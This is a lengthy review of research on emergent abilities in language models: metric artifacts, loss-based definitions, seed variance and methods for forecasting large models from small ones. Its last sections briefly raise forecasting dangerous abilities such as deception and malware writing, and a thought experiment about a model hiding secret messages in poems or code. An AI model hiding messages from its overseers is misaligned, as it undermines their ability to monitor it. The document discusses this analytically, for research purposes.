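Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four GPT-3 models then available from OpenAI, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump, while token edit distance improved steadily on the same outputs. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as $p^m$ implies.

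They then generated more test questions and found that all four models did better than chance even on exact match. So on these tasks, abilities that the definition by scale would count as absent in smaller models were present, but succeeded too rarely for the original test to detect. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, found the same with models of 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They had each model answer a question until an answer passed, up to 100,000 times. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

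Berti and colleagues doubt that token edit distance measures arithmetic. If a model gives 2724 for a sum whose answer is 9724, it has one wrong token but is out by 7,000. This is a good reason not to grade arithmetic that way, but it matters less here because Schaeffer and colleagues used the metric to find out whether the chance of a correct token was rising smoothly. For that purpose, the size of the numerical error doesn't matter. Berti and colleagues object more convincingly that the GPT-3 curves are somewhat irregular and that the match with the formula is only "qualitative", with no error bounds. The curves also cover only four models. Berti and colleagues add that the extra test data looks smooth partly because Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model looks gradual.

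Outsiders couldn't query most other model families, so the second test used published results from BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues applied an emergence score that the benchmark's creators had devised. If $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the scores of successively larger models on one task,

$$\text{emergence score} = \pm\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}},$$

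with a plus sign if the best model is larger than the worst. This divides the overall change by the size of a typical step. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics had any task and model family that scored as possibly emergent. A list of emergent cases that Wei had labelled by hand involved only four metrics, and two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the cases.

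According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only if its emergence score was above 100. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have an overall change of 85 points and steps of 5, 10 and 70. Dividing the overall change by the median step of 10 gives an emergence score of only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump. Percentages can't differ by more than 100 points, so an emergence score above 100 requires a median step smaller than one point. The emergence score also depends on which models researchers trained. Adding small models that all get about 5% would shrink the median step and raise the emergence score without changing the jump.

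This criticism does not affect the hand-labelled list, which supports the same conclusion. The 92% would also be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks use exact match or multiple-choice grade, because most emergent cases would then involve those metrics whatever the cause. Stronger evidence is that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and the jumps rarely appear under the other metrics.

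Schaeffer and colleagues also used the Brier score to rescore some of the multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal probability, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest, so lower scores are better.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, reply that a better Brier score does not necessarily mean a model is better at the task. If four options are equally often correct, a model that always puts all its probability on the first has a Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option a quarter has 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress. They worked out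 the corresponding baselines for the four LaMDA tasks, guessing that the published scores had been divided by the number of options, and concluded that only the largest model beat them. If their guess is right, the smooth curves mostly show small models becoming less confident in their wrong answers, and the ability still appears only at the largest size.

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the count jumped. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if every character in a set was right. This shows that a metric can create a jump by itself, but it can't show that metrics created the jumps others had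 reported in language models.

Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they say that nothing in their paper rules out emergent abilities in language models. They could not examine PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which supplied several of Wei and colleagues' cases. They also accept that some jumps might come from real breaks in a scaling law and others from metrics. Their warning that, among so many combinations of task, metric and model family, a few curves will look like jumps by chance deserves more attention. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations (they put it at a million, apparently by mistake).

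### Jumps that survive partial credit

Wei answers in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that exact match is often what people care about. Anyone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Windows on Theory makes a related point about reasoning, where one wrong step can ruin everything after it, so the task itself requires every step to be right. Both points are correct and explain why a jump matters, but they don't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues' account of how it arises.

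Wei's other reply does challenge that account. When models transcribe words into the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss on the correct answer itself has a large kink as scale grows. That account depends on a smooth loss, so it cannot explain this case. Wei also shows BIG-Bench tasks on which several partial-credit metrics rise sharply at the same scale.

Later studies report similar cases. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and others, who mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text and measured how well models learned the facts in them. They found a sharp transition as the models grew and another as the share of biographies increased, and both were visible in the loss. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracks, over the course of training, how much more probability a model assigns to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical counterpart.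 For most grammatical phenomena, this margin grew over the same period as accuracy, while the overall training loss fell smoothly. The overall loss can evidently hide changes in particular abilities.

With multiple-choice tests, much of the disagreement is about which continuous quantity to look at. As a model learns what an answer looks like, it can give more probability to the right and wrong options at the same time. Du and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the loss on right and wrong options fell together and separated only at the end of training. The loss on the right option therefore improves smoothly, but the model's preference for that option over the others changes little until late in training.

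*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) followed individual questions across five model families. On one science test, the log-probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. After dividing by the total probability of all the available options, this was true of only 40%. Switching to the Brier score did not restore the relationship. Whether a model chooses correctly also depends on how it divides probability among the wrong options. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.4, it will choose correctly if the other 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, but incorrectly if one of them has it all. Schaeffer's 2023 paper had suggested that continuous metrics make improvement predictable, but for multiple choice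 this is only true of metrics that ignore the wrong options.

The formula $p^m$ also implies that plotting $\log(-\log s)$ against $\log N$, where $s$ is the exact-match score, should give a straight line. Hu and colleagues proved that if the steps of a task follow power laws with different exponents, the line bends toward slower progress, because the hardest step increasingly limits the score. They measured eight BIG-Bench tasks built around deliberately unusual patterns. On five, the line bent the other way and progress accelerated. The other three had gaps in the data for the smallest models. Multiplying the chances of success on several steps cannot produce this acceleration if each step follows a power law.

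They suggest that a model may contain several internal circuits for a task, and that larger models come to rely on one that improves faster with size. They call their check of this idea superficial. Each task had only 20 questions, and the largest model was tiny by current standards, so the result is suggestive at best. Still, the check tests the proposed mechanism more directly than comparing two metrics does.

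### Defining emergence by loss

Du and colleagues' main experiment is the most systematic reply. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokens and nearly the same design. They trained each model on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 datasets. They also trained 28 smaller models, each on a fixed amount of text.

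Models with the same pre-training loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems in English, and the same problems translated into Chinese. On these, all three large models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

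To test the mirage argument, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. The turning point stayed in the same place. Before it, the Brier score improved only by falling towards 0.75, which they argue is not progress.

Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, with performance climbing gradually once the loss is below 2.2. This is not the sudden transition that Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain away, but it does contradict the idea that a continuous metric will always reveal steady improvement in small models. The evidence for the turning point comes from three training runs, since none of the 28 smaller models got clearly beyond chance on those four datasets. Du and colleagues also did not try partial credit on the mathematics problems, where $p^m$ would be most likely to apply.

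They propose to define an ability as emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This keeps the form of the definition by scale and changes the variable. It also explains some of the movement in Wei and colleagues' thresholds. If an ability appears at a loss $\eta$, and the amount of training text is fixed so that $L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, it appears in models with at least

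$$N^* = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

parameters. Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. With more training text, $L_\infty$ is lower, so a smaller model is enough. Take an imaginary ability that appears at a loss of 2.0. According to DeepMind's formula, a model trained on 300 billion tokens needs about 200 billion parameters to reach that loss, and one trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 13 billion. The threshold in parameters falls by a factor of 15, but the threshold in loss is the same.

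The new definition can also rank Gopher and Chinchilla, which the three measures of scale could not do consistently. But it works only where losses are comparable. Du and colleagues acknowledge that loss depends on a model's tokenizer and training text, so the figure of 2.2 does not apply to another laboratory's models. They suggest measuring all models on one public text, with a correction for vocabulary.

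Defining emergence by loss would still leave problems. Berti and colleagues cite work in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities after a shift in the data. Reinforcement learning can also add abilities without changing pre-training loss, as it did for Claude Sonnet. The definition therefore suits a family of base models trained on the same body of text, but is of little use for finished products.

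### When the same recipe gives different results

Chance in training can also affect a model's score, but all these studies treat the score as if the model's size and recipe determined it. A number called the random seed sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples, and laboratories normally train only one large model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, asked what the curves would look like with hundreds of models of each size.

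Researchers trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, training 200 models from different random seeds at each size. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As model size increased, the share of successful models and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size.

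Suppose successful models score 90%, failed ones score 0%, and the chance that a training run succeeds is 30% at one size and 60% at the next. Over many runs, the average score rises from 27% to 54%, but somebody who trains one model of each size may well see 0% and then 90%. Zhao and colleagues trained models on a counting task, using 250 random seeds at each size. With the same data and settings, scores jumped sharply as size increased for one seed and followed an almost straight line for another.

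The models still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. They chose this measure because one wrong token is enough to make a sum wrong. The result counts against the mirage argument, because it means that individual models tend either to have learned the method or not. It also counts against reading a jump as the size at which an ability becomes possible. Successful models first appeared quite suddenly, at three layers in one series and at a width of two attention heads in another, but most runs at those sizes still failed. There was a minimum size, but a series with only one run at each size would probably overestimate it.

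Training hundreds of large models would be far too expensive, so for a more realistic test the researchers used two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training on news mixed with different shares of MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each share. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero. With 10% MMLU, some copies scored near zero and the rest scored 25% or more. With more than 20% MMLU, every copy scored roughly 25% or higher. The larger model reached that level in every run with 10% MMLU. The loss on MMLU answers also fell into clusters, and a statistical test gave strong evidence against a single cluster ($p < 0.001$). The ordinary training loss formed one smooth hump.

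Since guessing scores 25% on MMLU, the two groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to reply with one of the four options at all, which is a real but modest ability. Retraining the top of a finished model is also an imperfect substitute for training it from scratch, and nobody knows how much large models vary from run to run. Zhao and colleagues' results therefore can't establish that any entry in Wei and colleagues' survey was due to luck. But they show that one model per size is too few to rule luck out, and that "small models lack the ability" may be true of only some training runs. A more careful definition by scale would refer to the chance that a model of a given size and recipe acquires the ability.

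Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of them. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' view that the jumps come from the scoring, but it doesn't rule out jumps in the models themselves, because the models were trained with many different recipes. If each recipe has its own threshold, averaging across recipes will give a gradual curve even if performance jumps within each one.

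### Smooth curves and the sum of the parts

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. It leaves open which jumps reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. Test scores alone don't show which ones do, whether or not the scoring gives partial credit.

Schaeffer claimed more than his findings support. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, he said that bigger models perform better but that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His experiments compared whole models with each other and did not examine their parts, so they could not have produced evidence either way.

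The confusion comes partly from the 2023 paper itself. It opens with Anderson and with properties that nobody could predict even from exact knowledge of a system's microscopic details, then defines emergence as sharp, unpredictable change with scale. Its experiments address the second idea, while its remark about parts concerns the first. Berti and colleagues distinguish the two, writing that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense.

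A jump can even be predictable from a model's parts. Windows on Theory describes small networks learning parity, or whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Both the error and the loss drop suddenly during training, but the weights on the relevant bits grow gradually throughout, so someone who knew which weights to watch could predict the drop.

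## Whether larger models can be predicted from smaller ones

Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict emergent abilities. Other researchers have since tested this by forecasting larger models' scores using only the smaller models in the same family, then comparing the forecasts with the actual scores. The accuracy depends heavily on the forecasting method. On one set of mathematics problems, two methods forecast a large model's score from the same small models, and one missed by 13 percentage points while the other missed by at most 3.

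### The worry about dangerous abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic described large models as combining a predictable overall loss with unpredictable specific abilities. Because the loss is predictable, a company can be fairly confident that a bigger training run will produce a better model, and so it pays for one. But the company can't infer from the loss what the model will be able to do. The worry behind this research is that a harmful ability that every smaller model lacked could appear without warning.

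"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" compares predicting a model's abilities to forecasting the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than a particular day. Any single task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss barely moves. Suppose sums make up one in a million tokens of the text used to measure the loss. If the loss on those tokens fell from 2 to 0, the overall loss would fall by 0.000002, too little to notice on a scaling curve.

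Ganguli and colleagues give the example of a series of Google models that write computer programs. The share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after rising very little over the previous two orders of magnitude in model size. The rise was abrupt, but Ganguli and colleagues looked at the curve afterwards and did not try any forecasts, so the example doesn't show that every forecast would have missed it.

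### Forecasting scores from loss

An obvious approach has two steps. A scaling law forecasts the larger model's loss $L$, and a second formula, fitted to small models, turns the loss into a score $y$. A common choice for the second formula is

$$y = a\,e^{cL} + b,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants for the task.

To check how often this works, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, sorted 46 tasks from an earlier study by the shape of their curves. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, closely followed a formula of this kind. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were very noisy, showed no trend or jumped. Only the jumps resemble what Wei and colleagues described, so the remaining 61% is not the share of abilities that are emergent. A different formula might also fit some of those tasks. But someone with only small models often can't tell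 which kind of curve a task will follow.

The curves also depended on details of the experiment. To compare models trained on different text, researchers must measure their loss on some common text, and there is no obvious choice. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, one training corpus looked better than another when the common text was web pages, but worse when it was computer code. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, and highlighted three whose curves differed between the studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss, which reflects poor data more than an unpredictable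 ability. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may overcome many of these problems.

Multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. In their 2024 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that fluctuations in these probabilities don't average out over a long test. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is close to beating the right answer, so gains and losses have no reason to cancel. Among questions where models gave the right answer the same probability, the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting every option on every question separately, but leave open whether that would work. Their evidence, which consists of correlations between scores and compute, explains why these forecasts are hard but doesn't show that they are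 impossible.

A flat overall score can hide opposing trends on easy and hard questions. Berti and colleagues describe work by Wu and Lo, who divided test questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on the hard questions fell before they rose, while scores on the easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. These trends cancelled out until both were rising, when the overall score jumped. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, and their forecasts for MMLU, arithmetic and a Persian question-answering test beat those from a single S-shaped curve. However, they needed existing results to sort the questions by difficulty, so the method may not work as well on a new test.

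### Forecasting one test from others

Most model families have only three to five members, too few to show the shape of a steep curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, addressed this by combining 77 models from 21 families. They found that three combinations of the models' scores on eight standard benchmarks accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80%, and the other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming.

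They treat these three numbers as a model's capabilities, $S$, and assume that

$$\sigma^{-1}(E) \approx \beta^{\top} S + \alpha, \qquad S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f,$$

where $E$ is the model's error rate on a new task, $C$ is its training compute, and $\sigma^{-1}$ reverses the S-shaped function $\sigma$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ belong to the task and are the same for every family. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently family $f$ turns compute into capabilities. This is close to the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted later, but with three capabilities in place of one.

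Ruan and colleagues normally fitted the formula to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and used it to forecast the other 30. They tried it on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Forecasts based on the capabilities were accurate, and much better than those based on training compute alone. With so many models on the graph, the apparent jumps became smooth curves. They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts held up, which is better evidence than a good fit to models that already existed.

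The method is less helpful for planning a training run, because it forecasts a model's score on one test from its scores on others, which don't exist before training. A developer could first estimate the model's capabilities from compute, using earlier models in the same family, but that adds another source of error. The method also needs some models that do slightly better than chance. Ruan and colleagues had the opposite problem on the two arithmetic tasks, where so many of the smaller models were nearly perfect that the compute limit had to be lowered to a quarter to make the forecast worth attempting.

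### Helping small models to succeed

If every available model scores at chance, almost any curve that starts flat will fit the results. To get more information, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned small models on the task. Fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher pre-training loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models began to improve.

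Snell and colleagues describe a score as flat until the loss $L$ falls to some point $E$, after which it rises in a straight line:

$$\text{score} = A\max(E-L,\,0)+B, \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + c.$$

Here $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, $A$ is the slope, $B$ is the score before any improvement, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $c$ are fitted constants. To forecast when an ordinary prompted model will start to improve, they set $D$ to the number of examples in the prompt. With the invented values $k=0.05$, $\alpha=1$ and $c=1.75$, models fine-tuned on 5,000 examples would begin to improve at a loss of 2.18, and models fine-tuned on 500 at 2.06. A model with five examples in its prompt would begin to improve at 1.83.

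They fitted the formula to copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the loss at which improvement began. They then discarded the later copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. It worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model on MMLU, and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The figure was 2.3 times on CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognise grammatical sentences, and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

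These forecasts concerned abilities that the small models lacked, so they contradict the claim that small models contain no usable evidence. But the forecasts reach only a short way ahead. In five of the six cases from Wei and colleagues' survey in the earlier table, the gap between neighbouring models was more than 4.3-fold. A margin of 0.1 in loss can also correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues forecast that LLaMA 2 would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at a loss about 0.15 below that of its 70-billion-parameter version. They estimated that this loss corresponded to roughly 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No such model existed to check the forecast.

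Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning has this effect. It might speed up a change that more pre-training would cause, or it might bring out something the small model could already do. In the second case, abilities described as "absent in smaller models" would seem absent partly because of how researchers had prompted those models.

A newer method leaves the models unchanged and makes the test easier. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of hint. A model may see the beginning of a worked solution or a whole solution with some words hidden, or a stronger "teacher" model may help choose each token of the answer. The researchers tested hints on Delphi, a series of models that others had trained on one recipe, and added some runs of their own. Without hints, Delphi models scored close to zero on GSM8K until about $10^{22}$ FLOPs. When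 they saw solutions with half the words hidden, every model from $9\times10^{18}$ FLOPs upwards scored above 7%.

Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, much as they did with scale. The researchers therefore fitted one formula to both:

$$\text{score} = \max\big(F,\; l + (A-l)\,\sigma(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big),$$

where $C$ is training compute, $H$ is the amount of help, $F$ is the lowest score, and $l$ and $A$ are the limits of the S-shaped curve. On the rising part of the curve, a given amount of help is worth a fixed multiple of compute. After fitting the formula to small models with varying amounts of help, a forecaster sets $H$ to zero and $C$ to the compute of the larger model.

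The largest Delphi model, which took $10^{23}$ FLOPs, scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A forecast from models with at most a thousandth of that compute, given hints by a teacher that could see the solutions, was within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the target's compute only reduced the error to 12 points. Across five model families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary method's error could be much larger than the median. From the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, it forecast almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model on a mathematics competition, but the model scored 12%. The forecast with hints was 3 points off.

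Only one of the five families was built as a series on a single recipe, so the thousandfold result comes from one case. That result also needed several training runs at most sizes. With one run per size, the average error with the teacher rose from 3.3 points to 10.2, as one might expect if chance in training matters as much as Zhao and colleagues found. The main comparison left out cases where every model in a family scored zero, so it shows little about false alarms, where the method forecasts an ability that never appears.

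Other work from 2026 has mixed results. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the training records of existing models to predict how accuracy will change. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, though that average could still include large errors on the few tasks where accuracy jumps. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that forecasts from compute are often reliable when researchers control the training, but that the trends frequently break down in realistic settings. Wei and colleagues' phrase "cannot be predicted" is now too strong for a laboratory that has a consistent series of models and a test with worked solutions, but it is still fair for many people who have only a handful of published scores.

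### Does in-context learning explain the abilities away?

According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and others (2023) concluded that supposed emergent abilities come from in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language, and are therefore "not truly emergent". Lu and others tested four model families on 22 tasks, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Without examples, the models did little better than chance on all but two tasks. One of these tested knowledge of Hindu mythology, which a model could have memorised, and the other tested grammar with made-up words.

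The conclusion doesn't follow if "emergent" has Wei and colleagues' meaning, because their definition applies whatever the cause of an ability. If in-context learning is itself weak in small models and strong in large ones, then Lu and others have moved the emergence from many separate tasks to one general ability. Berti and colleagues describe a study that supports this. Researchers found attention heads that handle abstract patterns in the prompt in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but not reliably in the four versions of GPT-2, which have at most 1.5 billion. (GPT-2 is also older and learned from less text, so size may not be the only reason.)

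Moving the emergence is still progress, because one surprise is easier to study than dozens, and it can also help with forecasting. Berti and colleagues describe how Elhady and others continued training Llama 2 7B on Basque text, with or without some English mixed in. The two versions reached almost the same loss on Basque, so a forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed the difference between them. The version with English gained eight points on Basque tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar jump. Simple puzzles, such as working out from examples that the answer is the largest number in a list, revealed the difference earlier. The version without English had lost nearly all its in-context learning within 2,000 steps, well before the gap in test scores was clear.

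But in-context learning alone doesn't explain why abilities appear at different sizes. In Wei and colleagues' survey, GPT-3 first beat chance on three-digit sums at 13 billion parameters, where it got only 8% of the additions right, and on four- and five-digit sums at 175 billion. Memory and knowledge of language might explain the difference, but it would still be unclear why they become sufficient for different tasks at different sizes.

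Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, objects that Lu and others don't make clear what they would accept as truly emergent. He suspects they want an ability that comes only from the model's internal states, without help from the prompt. He rightly points out that a model does nothing without an input. He also argues that nothing at the level of individual neurons distinguishes examples from the task, but this objection is weaker, because an experimenter can still add or remove the examples and see what changes.

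Berti and colleagues think newer models cast doubt on the findings, and cite Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 96.4% on GSM8K, but a high score alone doesn't show what caused it. Lu and others also suggest that models trained to follow instructions use in-context learning implicitly, even when the prompt has no examples. That could be right, but the theory is hard to disprove if any success without examples can count as implicit in-context learning.

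### Unpredictable by which method?

The Delphi forecasts show that whether an ability is predictable depends on the forecasting method. An ordinary curve failed to predict the large model's score from the small models, but a curve with hints predicted the same score from the same models. If emergence requires unpredictability, the ability was emergent for a forecaster in 2022 and stopped being emergent when someone invented a better method, though the models had not changed.

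One way to avoid this is to specify the forecasting method in the definition. If the method is to extend a curve drawn through small models' scores, an ability it fails to predict will always count as emergent. But emergence then depends on one rather poor way of forecasting. The other way is to drop unpredictability and keep only the comparison between small and large models. This gives a clear definition for any one training recipe, but it leaves out the unpredictability that alarmed Ganguli and colleagues.

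A sharp change can still be predictable. Berti and colleagues report that Gu and others found sudden transitions in how well models learned facts from made-up biographies, and derived a formula for where these transitions occur. A model with $M$ parameters starts to learn facts whose frequency is above roughly $1/M^{\alpha+1}$, where $\alpha$ is the exponent in the scaling law for the rest of the text. If $\alpha$ is 0.34, a model twice as large can learn facts that are about 2.5 times rarer. Someone who knew the formula's constants could predict the jump from the training recipe, even if every smaller model had learned none of the facts.

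Defenders of the definition by scale can accept that prediction depends on a method and still argue that prediction from smaller models is the kind that matters. A company has to choose its data and commit its money before it trains a model. Snell and colleagues point out that policymakers need time to prepare for abilities such as deception or writing malicious software. Both groups can study smaller models, but not the parts of a model that doesn't exist yet, so they need to know whether the best method available today would give them enough warning. Earthquakes are unpredictable in this sense, even if seismologists might one day be able to predict them.

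This is a strong argument for forecasting from small models, and it suggests a more useful form of the definition, one that specifies the best available method, how much larger the new model is and how large an error is acceptable. A regulator could check and act on a claim such as "No current method forecasts this ability from models with a tenth of the compute".

Dangerous abilities are harder to forecast than school mathematics. Fine-tuning requires examples of the dangerous task, and hints require a correct solution or a model that can already do the task. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try hints on safety tests, though they think researchers could replay the first part of a successful attempt as a hint and let the model finish it. They estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's test of hacking skill costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model, so measuring a small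 success rate, which takes many attempts, would be expensive.

All these methods also require someone to have thought of the test. Ganguli and colleagues note that people can give a model any input, and that its developers may not know about an ability until someone happens to ask for it. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could get it to discuss any subject. Developers can overlook such an ability in a finished model as easily as in a planned one, so better extrapolation from smaller models would not help.

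## Defining emergence by how hard behaviour is to predict from a model's parts

Holtzman and colleagues wrote their 2023 paper about finding out what an existing large model does, a task for which better forecasts from small models are little help. They define emergent behaviours as behaviours of a whole system that are "hard to predict from the dynamics of lower level subcomponents". In a language model, the subcomponents, or parts, include weights, neurons and attention heads, and their dynamics are the rules by which they turn inputs into outputs. The definition doesn't mention size, so researchers can apply it to one model without training others.

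Holtzman and colleagues barely argue for this definition. They note that language researchers usually define emergence by scale, call their own version "much simpler" and state it in one sentence. They do not say that the definition by scale is wrong. Their main aim is to persuade researchers to describe what models do before trying to explain how they do it.

### Molecules and waves

The definition comes from the study of complex systems. In *Complex Systems*, Newman (2011) writes that the field has no precise definition of a complex system, but that most researchers would accept a system of many interacting parts whose collective behaviour is "more than the sum of their individual behaviors". He calls these collective behaviours emergent and then describes a complex system as one that displays emergent behaviour, which is nearly circular. His description also doesn't mention prediction.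 A whole can be more than the sum of its parts and still be easy to predict. For example, a clockmaker knows before assembling a clock that it will tell the time, even though no single gear does.

Two other passages in Newman's survey concern prediction. In the abstract, he writes that the collective behaviour "does not follow trivially" from the behaviour of the parts. In a note on Anderson's essay, he adds that large systems often obey their own laws, such as the law relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and that these laws are hard, and sometimes impossible, to derive from the underlying theory. Holtzman and colleagues quote the passage about sums, but their definition is closer to these two.

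Holtzman and colleagues describe a complex system as having at least two levels. At the lower level, people can at least partly predict how neighbouring parts affect each other. At the higher level, many such interactions together form patterns that people can recognise. Their example is the ocean. Chemists understand the water molecule well, including which regions of it carry a slight positive or negative charge. Ocean waves are regular enough to study in their own right, but knowing about the charges does little to help predict them. The paper quotes the complexity scientist John Holland, who explains that the interactions are non-linear. This means that nobody can work out what a trillion molecules do by adding up what each does alone. In a language model, the neurons are at the lower level and copying is one of the patterns at the higher level.

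### A model that nobody can retrain

The paper opens with a thought experiment. An industrial laboratory releases a new kind of language model, the Newformer, which beats every Transformer on the vast majority of benchmarks. It has no attention heads, and the usual training algorithm would not work on some of its components. Other laboratories confirm the results, even on new tests. The training data is public, but training cost so much that nobody can afford to repeat it, not even the original laboratory. Researchers build scaled-down versions, but these lack both the performance and the interesting behaviours of the original.

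Most existing tools would be useless here. Holtzman and colleagues point out that something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. Before the Transformer, many language models used LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory. Researchers had ways to visualise the gates that control this memory. Transformers have no such gates, so these methods didn't work on them, and researchers moved on without ever fully explaining how LSTM language models worked.

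Questions about behaviour would still apply after the change. Researchers could ask whether the Newformer repeats phrases more often than its training text does, whether it needs fewer examples in a prompt than a Transformer, and whether it tends to copy its input word for word when asked for a paraphrase. They would not arrive at these questions from test scores alone. In another of the paper's thought experiments, somebody notices that a new model can hide a secret message in other text it writes, such as a poem or code. There would probably be no benchmark for this ability, because nobody had thought of it.

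The Newformer is consistent with the definition by scale. Its small versions lack the behaviours and the full-sized model has them, so any ability among them is emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition too. From that label, researchers would learn only that they could not predict the large model's behaviour from the small versions, which they already knew. They would still have to find out what the large model did.

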